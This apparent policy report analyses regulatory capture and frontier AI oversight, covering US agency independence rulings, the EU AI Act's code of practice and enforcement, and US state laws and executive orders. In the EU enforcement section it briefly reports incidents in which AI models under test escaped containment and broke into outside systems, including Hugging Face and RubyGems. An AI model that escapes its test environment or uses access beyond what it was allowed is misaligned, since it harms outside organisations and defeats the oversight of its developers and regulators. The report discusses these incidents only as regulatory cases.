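A private body run by its members leaves the most room for capture, especially if the supervising agency seldom rejects its rules. The members write those rules openly and lawfully, and the cases of the Nasdaq dealers and the paid assessors show how the people who pay can benefit. Unrecorded talks before a rule is proposed probably leave the next most room, judging by how lopsided the EPA and Volcker figures are. Guidance can be subject to the same unrecorded influence for as long as it is in force, because an agency never has to open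 it to comment.

It is harder to judge how vulnerable enforcement is to capture. The FTC deals with thousands of companies in many industries, so no single company can easily capture it, but companies under investigation negotiate with it in private. An agency that dealt only with frontier developers would lack the protection of overseeing many industries. It would regulate a handful of very rich companies that know much more about the subject than it does, which is close to the situation Stigler described.

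### Capture by inaction

Some writers conclude that it would be safer not to create an AI regulator. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that rapid innovation, unequal information and concentrated resources make AI especially prone to capture, so laws meant to protect the public could expose it to a less visible danger. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* adds that the threat comes not only from developers but also from teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies, who might press a central regulator to protect their work from AI. Carpenter and Moss also accept that groups other than the regulated industry can capture an agency.

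These are good reasons to design an agency carefully, but they don't show that having no agency would avoid capture. An industry that wants no rules can keep a subject off the agenda, delay a required rule or persuade officials not to enforce one. It can also use federal power to override state laws. In the 1990s and early 2000s, the OCC and another federal bank regulator ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the lenders they supervised, and Carpenter and Moss treat such rulings as a common tool of deregulation. Federal attempts to override state AI laws could work the same way, although supporters may sincerely believe one national standard would be better.

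Capture by inaction is the hardest kind to prove, because a rule that no one proposes has no comments to count. The unfinished rule on bankers' bonuses is a plausible example. Financial firms lobbied heavily against it, but the need for several agencies to act jointly might explain the delay on its own. Inaction on frontier AI is similarly hard to attribute to capture. Developers have lobbied against some bills, and Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI, but Congress fails to pass most bills, including many that no industry opposes.

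## Procedural protections against capture

Congress traditionally tried to protect regulators from capture by making them independent, but mainly of the president. An agency can be independent of the president without being independent of the industry it regulates, and vice versa.

William Humphrey, who joined the FTC in 1925, could legally be dismissed only for cause. He also had close ties to lumber companies that had suffered bad publicity from an FTC investigation, as Justice Neil Gorsuch recounts in his concurrence in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). The Federal Reserve's governors have 14-year terms, but commercial banks own and operate the regional Reserve Banks beneath them, as the Court noted in *Trump v. Cook*. In early 2009, the chair of the New York Reserve Bank's board was also a director and shareholder of Goldman Sachs, which the Federal Reserve supervised.

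Frances Kelsey resisted industry pressure at the FDA, even though the agency sits inside a cabinet department and the president can fire its head at will. She reviewed new drugs, and from 1960 a drug company repeatedly pressed her to approve thalidomide, a sedative. She kept asking for better safety data, and by the end of 1961 doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects.

### The independent commission

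The FTC has the classic design of an independent commission. Five commissioners share its powers, so no official decides alone. No more than three may belong to the same party, which gives the minority a chance to object in public. Their seven-year terms are staggered, so a new president inherits most of the members. The statute let the president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

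Independence in practice did not always match the statutes. SEC commissioners never had formal removal protection, but presidents mostly acted as if they did. FTC commissioners did have it, yet the agency's priorities still shifted with each administration, partly because the president chooses the chair and influences the budget. None of these features limits whom commissioners meet, where they worked before or where they go next.

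### Trump v. Slaughter

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He did not claim any of the statute's grounds for removal. Slaughter sued, relying on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), in which the Supreme Court had unanimously upheld the same provision after President Roosevelt dismissed Humphrey.

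On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled six to three against Slaughter. Chief Justice John Roberts began with the Constitution's grant of "the executive Power" to one president. He reasoned that a president cannot carry out the laws alone, and can answer for subordinates only if he is free to dismiss those he no longer trusts. Roberts also cited the First Congress, which set up the first departments in 1789 on the understanding that the president could remove their heads.

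*Humphrey's Executor* had avoided this conclusion by treating the FTC as an aid to Congress and the courts, with no executive power. Roberts replied that the FTC writes binding rules, decides cases internally and sues companies under some 80 statutes, all of which is executive work. He also doubted that commissions had ever been free of political influence, since an agency that the president cannot control tends to depend more on Congress. The Court overruled what remained of the 1935 decision.

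Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissented. She argued that the Constitution does not mention removal and that Congress and more than a dozen presidents had built agencies in reliance on *Humphrey's Executor*. She accepted that accountability to the president is valuable, but she thought stability and impartial administration are too, and that the elected branches should decide how to balance them.

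She also explained that the other parts of the commission design are weak without removal protection, because a president can undo party balance by dismissing every member of the other party and can cut a seven-year term short at any time. When the Court ruled, the FTC had two commissioners left.

The ruling covers only the FTC, but dozens of agencies have similar provisions. In July, *Supreme Court tees up new test of FERC's political independence* (Farah, 2026) reported that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's independence would be tested next.

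### Trump v. Cook

The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve on the same day. President Trump had tried to remove Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, in August 2025 over allegations that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. The Federal Reserve Act allows removal only "for cause". The Court voted five to four to let Cook stay in office while she challenged the dismissal.

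According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), Roberts held that the president must give a governor notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, and that courts can review whether the cause is sufficient. He left the lower courts to decide whether the allegations against Cook were sufficient cause.

The majority upheld the governors' protection on historical grounds. The First Congress had created a national bank whose directors answered to private shareholders, and a second bank with similar independence followed. Roberts saw the Federal Reserve as their successor. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting, thought the exception needed more than a few paragraphs of justification and was in "serious tension" with *Slaughter*. Her objection is reasonable, since the Federal Reserve also writes binding rules for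 banks and fines them, the kind of work for which the FTC lost its protection. But the exception is unlikely to help an AI agency, which would have no counterpart from the 1790s.

### What Congress can still build

An AI commission could still have several members, staggered terms, required qualifications and seats for both parties, but the president could dismiss any member over a vote. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests that Congress could instead use procedural protections, such as requiring Senate confirmation for more officials, a quorum, or a supermajority for important decisions.

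If a commission needed four votes out of five and no party could hold more than three seats, the president's party would need at least one vote from outside it. A president who dismissed the opposition commissioners would leave the commission unable to act. These rules would make it harder to use the agency for favours or revenge, but they would not prevent capture by inaction, because an industry that wants no rules would be happy with a commission that cannot act. The Federal Election Commission has six members, allows no party more than three seats and needs four votes for most important decisions, and it has often deadlocked.

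Congress might also separate investigation from regulation. Roberts wrote that Congress may still create independent agencies to assist with its own work, and such an agency could test AI models and report its findings. If it could compel developers to hand over their models, however, a court might decide that it was enforcing the law against private parties and so belonged under the president. Without that power, it would depend on developers' willingness to cooperate. Even a purely investigative agency may lose its independence, because Sotomayor lists the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents, among the agencies likely to lose theirs.

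The Court also left open whether judges of specialist tribunals such as the Tax Court may keep their protection from removal. Congress could try a similar court for disputes between developers and an AI regulator, although it is not yet clear whether its judges could have that protection.

### Accountable to voters, or easier to lobby

Supporters of the *Slaughter* decision say that presidential control protects the public better than independence did. Roberts argued that it shows voters whom to blame and dismiss when an agency uses its power badly. Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* gives the example of Leachco, a small Oklahoma company that the Consumer Product Safety Commission pursued for four years over an alleged product hazard. An administrative judge sided with the company, but the commission set aside that ruling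 before dropping the case. A president with power over the commissioners could have intervened, although few presidents would notice such a small case.

A similar argument applies to capture. A little-known commission that deals with one industry every day may hear from few other people, while a president has to satisfy many groups and faces far more press attention.

Slaughter's answer, quoted in NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies*, is that presidents can now replace watchdogs with "lapdogs". A company that once had to persuade three commissioners may need to persuade only the president or a close adviser, who can then direct several agencies at once. Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, shares part of this concern. He wrote that a business out of favour with the White House might survive one agency's investigation but might not survive an FTC rule, a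 workplace safety case and an SEC prosecution as well. He wants the courts to enforce the limits on delegation more strictly, as he urged in 2019.

Research on White House review of rules partly supports the concern about lobbying. Simon Haeder and Susan Webb Yackee studied more than 1,500 reviewed rules and found that lobbying was associated with changes to the text. Changes were more likely when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. This does not prove that lobbying worked, because businesses may have lobbied on rules that officials already meant to change. In 2025 President Trump extended the review to many independent agencies, so more rules now pass through the same White House office.

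Voters can punish a president for giving in to an industry, but they choose a president on many issues at once and may never learn about a private meeting. Presidential control is therefore a better check on capture when the public can see who asked for what.

### Protections that do not depend on tenure

Several other protections remain lawful after *Slaughter*, and most of them add no time to rulemaking.

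| Protection | Time added to a rule | How a government could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent funding | None | Congress cuts it, or the agency's head declines the money |
| Meeting logs | Almost none | The agency drops them, unless a statute requires them |
| Cooling-off periods | None, but hiring may take longer | Congress repeals them, or officials grant waivers |
| Technical staff | Years to recruit, then a saving | Dismissals or budget cuts |
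| Inspectors | None | Fewer visits, or supervisors who ignore the findings |
| Enforcement by states | None | Congress overrides state law |
| Deadlines enforceable in court | None; they usually speed rules up | Congress extends them |
| Funded public advocates | Little for written comments, months if they can demand hearings | Congress stops the money |
| Duty to answer petitions | Little for any one rule, but staff leave other work | Officials refuse petitions with brief reasons |

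#### Protections that do not slow rules

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve, up to a cap, so it does not need Congress to approve its budget each year. Lenders argued that this violated the Constitution's Appropriations Clause. In May 2024 the Supreme Court rejected the argument, seven to two, because Congress had specified the money's source and purpose by law.

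Funding the CFPB through the Federal Reserve prevented lenders from lobbying for a smaller budget every year, but it did not protect the bureau from a hostile president. The CFPB's director lost removal protection in 2020. In February 2025 its acting head told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter, and that July Congress cut the cap on its funding by almost half. Congress could require a minimum payment to an AI agency so that its head could not cut off its funding.

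An agency's funding source also affects its risk of capture. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which regulated savings banks until 2011, was funded by fees from the banks it supervised. A Senate investigation found that Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008, had supplied 12 to 15% of the agency's revenue. An AI regulator that relied on fees from five or six frontier developers would be even more vulnerable to capture.

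Meeting logs are inexpensive. In most open FCC rulemakings, anyone who discusses the rule privately with officials must file a summary, normally within two business days. The White House office that reviews rules publishes records of its meetings with outsiders. From those records, the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, counted 5,759 participants over about ten years, of whom 65% represented regulated industry and 12% came from public interest groups. Publishing the records revealed this imbalance but did not correct it. For AI rules, logs would be more useful if they started when an agency began drafting, because early contacts are the most skewed toward industry.

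Cooling-off periods delay an official's move to industry. In 2002 the OCC's lead examiner at Riggs Bank left to work for the bank, which later admitted failing to report suspicious transactions. Congress responded in 2004 with a one-year ban on senior examiners working for a bank they had recently examined.

Post-employment restrictions affect how officials behave, though not always as Congress hoped. Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao studied a restriction that applies only to federal employees above a certain salary. They found that unusually many employees earned just under that salary, which suggests that some gave up pay to avoid the restriction. A long ban could also discourage engineers from joining an AI agency, because the most relevant jobs outside government are at the developers. A ban limited to companies whose models the engineer had personally assessed would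 deter fewer recruits.

An agency without its own technical staff has to trust the company it regulates. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees approve much of the 737 MAX on its behalf. After two crashes killed 346 people, a panel of international regulators concluded that the agency had not known enough about the flight-control software involved to assess it independently. The agency delegated the work partly because of heavy workloads, so capture alone does not explain the decision. An AI agency would also need technical staff to repeat verifiers' tests, as the researchers in Gujarat did with pollution readings.

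Technical staff may have less job security than before. Gorsuch notes that the government has moved tens of thousands of jobs into a category with weaker protection against dismissal. Law professor Gillian Metzger told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the *Slaughter* opinion is broad enough to give the president direct control over virtually all federal employees.

Inspectors give regulators information that a company did not choose to send. Banks that are among the largest in their Federal Reserve district receive more supervisory attention. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser compared these banks with similar banks elsewhere and found that the more closely supervised banks had less risky loans and no lower profits.

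Inspectors cannot help, however, if their superiors give in to industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every operating plant. In late 2001 it let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio postpone a safety inspection, and workers later found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor vessel's lid in one spot. The commission's inspector general, an internal watchdog, concluded that the commission had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner expense. That report came out only after workers had found the damage. Inspectors general also have little job security, and President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025.

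States can act when a federal agency does not, and their enforcement continues after a change of president. In 2002 New York's attorney general, using a 1921 state law, showed that Wall Street analysts had publicly recommended shares they privately thought were poor. The SEC joined the case, and in 2003 ten firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion.

But state officials are sometimes more lenient than federal ones. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues studied banks that federal and state examiners inspected alternately, and found that federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often. Overlap between two regulators helps whichever one is weaker, but it makes firms duplicate some work.

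Deadlines can overcome delay if someone outside the agency can enforce them. The FDA missed several deadlines for rules required by a 2011 food safety law. An advocacy group sued, and a 2014 settlement set new deadlines running to May 2016. The FDA finished the main rules roughly on schedule. But a group that controls the timetable may still have little influence over the content of the rules, as the EPA's toxic air rules showed.

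#### Protections that can slow rules

Funded public advocates influence the content of regulation more directly. Most US states have an office that represents household customers when a utility asks to raise its prices. Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller found that regulators set lower allowed profits for utilities in states with such an advocate. Part of the difference may arise because states that create advocates are already friendlier to consumers, but the study is still some of the better evidence for any of these protections.

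Advocates in utility cases can question witnesses and demand documents, which lengthens the hearings. In ordinary rulemaking, they could work within the existing comment period if they had money to hire experts before it opened. The FTC paid for this kind of participation in the 1970s. Critics complained that the agency mostly funded groups that agreed with it, and Congress repealed the funding authority in 1994. An AI statute could avoid that complaint by letting a separate body choose the advocate.

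A duty to answer petitions lets outsiders put a neglected danger on an agency's agenda. The APA sets no fixed deadline, and Coinbase waited 17 months for the SEC to refuse its petition. The main US chemicals law gives the EPA 90 days to answer certain petitions, and a petitioner whose petition is refused can ask a federal judge to consider the evidence afresh. Opponents of adding fluoride to drinking water petitioned under this law in November 2016, and the EPA refused about three months later. In September 2024 a judge ordered the agency to respond to the risk, and the government appealed.

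The deadline produced a quick answer, but the lawsuit kept EPA scientists and lawyers working for years on a subject the agency had not chosen. Companies can file petitions too, and a large developer could easily file more than a small AI agency could handle. Congress could limit the short deadline to petitions that present new evidence of serious harm. That would keep the number of petitions down, but outside researchers would need enough access to the models to produce the evidence.

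## The EU's rules for general-purpose AI

In 2024 the EU passed the AI Act, a general law that covers frontier models. Congress has not passed one. The Act uses several of the procedures that American agencies use, so its first two years offer some evidence of how those procedures work for frontier models.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office, which is part of the Commission, not an independent agency. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, pass EU laws together.

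### How the Act divides up the detail

The Act states the duties in broad terms. Every provider (the Act's word for a developer that puts a model on the EU market) must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the EU's term for frontier models, must also assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft. Four other kinds of text fill in the details.

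| Text | Who writes it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Binding |
| Guidelines | The Commission | Not binding on courts, but they show how the Commission will enforce the Act |
| Code of practice | Independent experts, in consultation with companies and others | Voluntary; signatories can rely on it to show compliance |
| Harmonised standard | Private European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Voluntary, but the law presumes that a firm following it complies |

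A delegated act is the closest equivalent to an American legislative rule. The Commission can use one only to change "non-essential" parts of a law, and only where that law allows it. Under Chapter XI of the AI Act, the Commission must first consult experts chosen by the member states, then send the finished act to Parliament and the Council. Either can block it within three months, or extend that period by another three. If neither objects, the act takes effect. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts.

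Congress could not copy the EU's legislative veto. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that one chamber cannot cancel an executive decision on its own, so Congress needs a joint resolution, which the president can veto. The EU's veto gives legislators much more control over an agency's updates, but delays each one by three to six months.

The Commission can issue guidelines faster than binding rules. In July 2025 it used them to clarify which models count as general-purpose, setting an indicative minimum of 10²³ training operations. The guidelines also say that a company modifying someone else's model normally becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. Although the guidelines are not binding, firms still have reasons to follow them.

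### The threshold for systemic risk

Under Article 51 of the Act, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes it has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition or of learning that it will. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that, according to the Act's preamble, providers should know in advance because they have to plan large training runs.

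A provider above the threshold can argue that its model is an exception, but *Article 52* requires it to submit the argument with its notification. The model stays in the category unless the Commission accepts the argument. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) says the argument must rest on what the model can do.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria include the model's size, its test results and how many businesses use it. From six months after a designation, a provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider it.

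This design deals fairly well with the problem that Judge Elrod raised about proxies. The provider has to make the case that a model above the EU's computation threshold should not be covered, and the Commission has to make the case that a model below it should be. The threshold alone therefore does not settle which models the law covers. In December 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model that rivalled leading American ones and, by most estimates, used fewer than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission could designate such a model without changing the threshold for everyone else, although it would need enough information about the model to justify doing so.

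The 10²⁵ threshold has become less selective. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) described it as a way to capture the most advanced models, which then came from a handful of companies. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and allows it to add benchmarks and other indicators. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the version of the Act consolidated to 27 July 2026. Raising it would let the AI Office concentrate on fewer models, but would also exclude some that are still capable enough to be dangerous.

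### Who wrote the code of practice

The AI Office began work on the code in September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, academics, civil society groups and copyright holders. It appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to run four working groups. They published drafts in November, December and March, took written comments on each, and released the final text on 10 July 2025.

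The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories must write a safety framework, assess each model before release, and in most cases bring in independent outside evaluators. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model and two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

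Model providers attended the same large meetings as everyone else but also had separate workshops with the chairs. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that this gave the companies privileged access, while other participants mostly had to rely on written comments and crowded online meetings. The Commission had said in advance that providers would have separate workshops because they would have to carry out the code, and that the AI Office would share minutes of the workshops with all participants.

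The Commission's reason is good for questions such as whether a test is feasible, but weaker for deciding which risks the code should cover. Sharing minutes is still more open than what American agencies usually do before proposing a rule.

The second draft of the code required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. The March draft moved it to a list of risks for possible consideration, and several legislators who had negotiated the Act objected. The final code requires signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

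This is not enough to prove capture under Carpenter and Moss's test. Companies had pressed for a narrower code, but the change was also reasonable to defend because the Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, whereas much simpler systems can also discriminate.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code of practice. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, and no leading Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope" of the Act. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties, but must show in another way that it meets them and can expect more questions from the AI Office.

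Meta's refusal to sign the code suggests that the companies did not get everything they wanted. It doesn't show that the code is strict enough, since a company may object to a weak code because it hopes to weaken it further.

### The timetable and what happened

| Step | Date in the 2024 Act | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Code of practice ready | 2 May 2025 | 10 July 2025 |
| Duties on model providers begin | 2 August 2025 | On time |
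| Commission can enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | On time |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (Mohrs and Zenner, 2024, *EU AI Act AI Office responsibilities infographic*). This gives a two-year exemption to the older models that the Commission knew most about.

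The code was ten weeks late, but the duties for high-risk uses of AI were delayed by a year or more. These duties cover particular uses rather than general-purpose models, and the Act left most of their technical detail to harmonised standards. The standards bodies missed their deadlines, and many member states were slow to set up authorities. By March 2026, only eight had notified the Commission of their contact points, which were due the previous August, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report that cites the European Parliament's research service.

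The Commission could not move the dates itself, so in November 2025 it proposed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus. Parliament and the Council signed it on 8 July 2026, and it came into force on 27 July, six days before the first group of high-risk duties would have applied. In the preamble to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the legislators attributed the delay to late standards and guidance and to delays in setting up national authorities.

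Industry wanted the delay too. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The missing standards were a real problem, because firms would have had to spend money on compliance without knowing what the standards required. But companies also help to write the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than half the members of the main committee came from companies or consultancies. There is no evidence that they were deliberately slow, but they have little reason to hurry if legislators postpone a duty whenever the standards are late.

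The rules for general-purpose models avoided this problem because they did not depend on a standard. The Act let providers rely on a code until a standard existed, and let the Commission write common rules if no adequate code was ready by August 2025.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on model providers were binding for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, test models, order changes to them, and restrict or recall them. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

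The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, who represents model providers, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the office asked some leading developers how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. The office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

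Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not name the companies. She told Euractiv that some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. That may be an efficient use of a small staff, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether a company avoided a request because it had given good answers or because it had good relations with the Commission.

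These requests followed incidents in which models under test broke into real systems. An OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of that report, adds that the AI Office found their voluntary disclosures insufficient. The requests Virkkunen described closely match those of August, so they may be the same ones.

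Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that OpenAI's models had earlier, in May, escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library. The Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had not filed the report that the Act required. OpenAI had also signed the code, which commits it to reporting such incidents, but the Commission could not yet impose fines.

#### Models that nobody has released

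Lawyers disagree about how far the new powers reach in such cases. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around "placing on the market", while these incidents involved models still in testing. The Commission holds that the duties on systemic risk apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement.

The duty to notify supports the Commission's position, because it can arise before training is complete. But the strongest sanctions, which are restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, achieve little against a model that is not on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit, of Trinity College Dublin, added that a provider can say it has shut a model down and is using another. He suggested that regulators specify which precautions they could require, such as cutting off internet access until a developer has fixed the problem.

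Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore". By early December the Commission had not announced a fine, a recall or a formal finding against any model provider, but four months is too short a time to call that weak enforcement.

#### The size of the office

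The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the new powers took effect, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The whole AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them do other work, such as funding research and supporting industry. The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office more to supervise, including AI systems built on a company's own general-purpose model. The legislators wrote in the preamble that the Commission should provide enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but the preamble is not binding and the money depends on the EU budget.

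The office has also opened complaint channels for the public, whistleblowers, and companies that build on other firms' models. These channels take few resources to run, and a unit of 36 people badly needs the information.

### Speed and capture

ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Legal duties on its developer began in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them a year later, three years and eight months after the release. That is close to the average time for a major American rule, and the EU's figure includes the time needed to pass the statute. The pace was respectable by the standards of regulation, though developers released and replaced several generations of models during that time.

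The second period, from an outdated rule to a revised one, should be shorter. The Commission can amend guidelines at any time and change the threshold in months. The code provides for a review at least every two years, and the Digital Omnibus made revision easier by removing the Commission's power to approve a code through a formal implementing act. Legislators justified this by noting that codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption that signatories comply.

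A code with so little legal force can bind companies only if they expect the AI Office to check whether it is adequate and whether they comply with it. The office must therefore be able to reject an inadequate code and to find that a signatory has not done what it promised.

In 2025, the Commission's ability to reject the code was doubtful. The Commission and the member states declared the code adequate on 1 August, the day before the duties began. If they had rejected it, providers would have had neither a code nor common rules to follow, as both the companies and the officials knew. The Commission would be in a stronger position when the code is next revised if it drafted common rules first, as Thomas proposes for an American supervisor whose industry body fails to act.

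The second ability depends mostly on staff. The code asks signatories to write their own frameworks and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, much as some banks estimated their own risk under Basel II. European supervisors had to inspect those banks' models and correct the results. The AI Office has the legal power to make similar checks, but it would need many more than 36 people to make them regularly.

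## Frontier AI oversight in the United States

The United States has no federal statute like the EU's. American developers must follow a few state laws, and the federal government reviews some new models under terms it has not published. A bill in the House of Representatives would create a federal regulator and replace much of the state legislation.

### State laws

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Every covered developer must publish a report when it releases a new model and notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Only the state attorney general can sue over violations, for up to $1 million each.

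SB 53 leaves agencies little to decide. The statute lists the subjects a framework must cover, and each developer chooses its own tests and limits. The Office of Emergency Services can let developers meet the reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule. From 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

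California's SB 53 did not need a rule to take effect, so its duties began three months after the governor signed it, avoiding the delay that the federal law on reporting cyberattacks faced. But the statute fixes the computation threshold, so a dangerous model below it stays outside the law until the legislature acts. Developers also assess their own risks, as banks did under Basel II, and no state official has the power to correct their assessments.

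New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 and the legislature amended in 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office that can write rules inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator. New York can therefore add detail without passing another statute, provided the office can recruit people who understand frontier models. The state attorney general enforces the Act.

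Illinois passed a related law, SB 315, in 2026. In a June essay, Amodei described all three as transparency laws that Anthropic had supported and argued that the risks now required binding regulation as well.

SB 53 improves on the FTC's privacy cases because a large developer cannot avoid the law by making no promises. But a developer could still comply fully by publishing a weak framework and following it.

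### Executive Order 14409 and its unpublished framework

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. President Trump responded on 2 June by signing an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave several departments 60 days to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities and design a voluntary review framework. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

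A participating developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and works with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The order also states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licences or permits for releasing a model.

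Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, which ended public access to both. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to delay a wider release. The administration cleared that release on 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps together amount to licensing, because every developer has now seen what can happen to a company the government wants to stop.

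The argument fits Parrillo's finding that firms tend to obey guidance when they depend on a regulator's goodwill. OpenAI's motive is an inference, since it might have accepted a short delay anyway. But a developer that knows the government can withdraw a released model has good reason to treat a request as an order. The Center, a frequent critic of the administration, concedes that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate.

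The complaint about secrecy is harder to answer. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported in October that it was still unpublished, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. The Center warns that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a model and refuse the other, or delay a company while clearing its competitor. Conner also wrote the Center's critique, so the two articles are not independent.

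The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for having the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, so that nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. The Federation suggests using federally funded research centres as assessors because they do not depend on developers for money. It also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish the criteria for trusted partners.

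Some secrecy is reasonable because publishing a hacking test would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass it. That does not justify hiding the procedure, the criteria for partners or the grounds for refusing a release. The Federation's proposal would add a step, but the assessors already have secure facilities and government contracts.

The federal process is faster than notice-and-comment rulemaking. Commerce acted against Anthropic within days, and OpenAI waited 12 days for its wider release. But the government gained this speed by giving up the public record that lets courts and outsiders see who asked for what. The arrangement could also disappear as quickly as the 2025 chip rule did, because it rests on an executive order.

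### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a wider proposal on 4 June 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) describes it as a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July the sponsors turned part of the draft into a separate bill, H.R. 9925 (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

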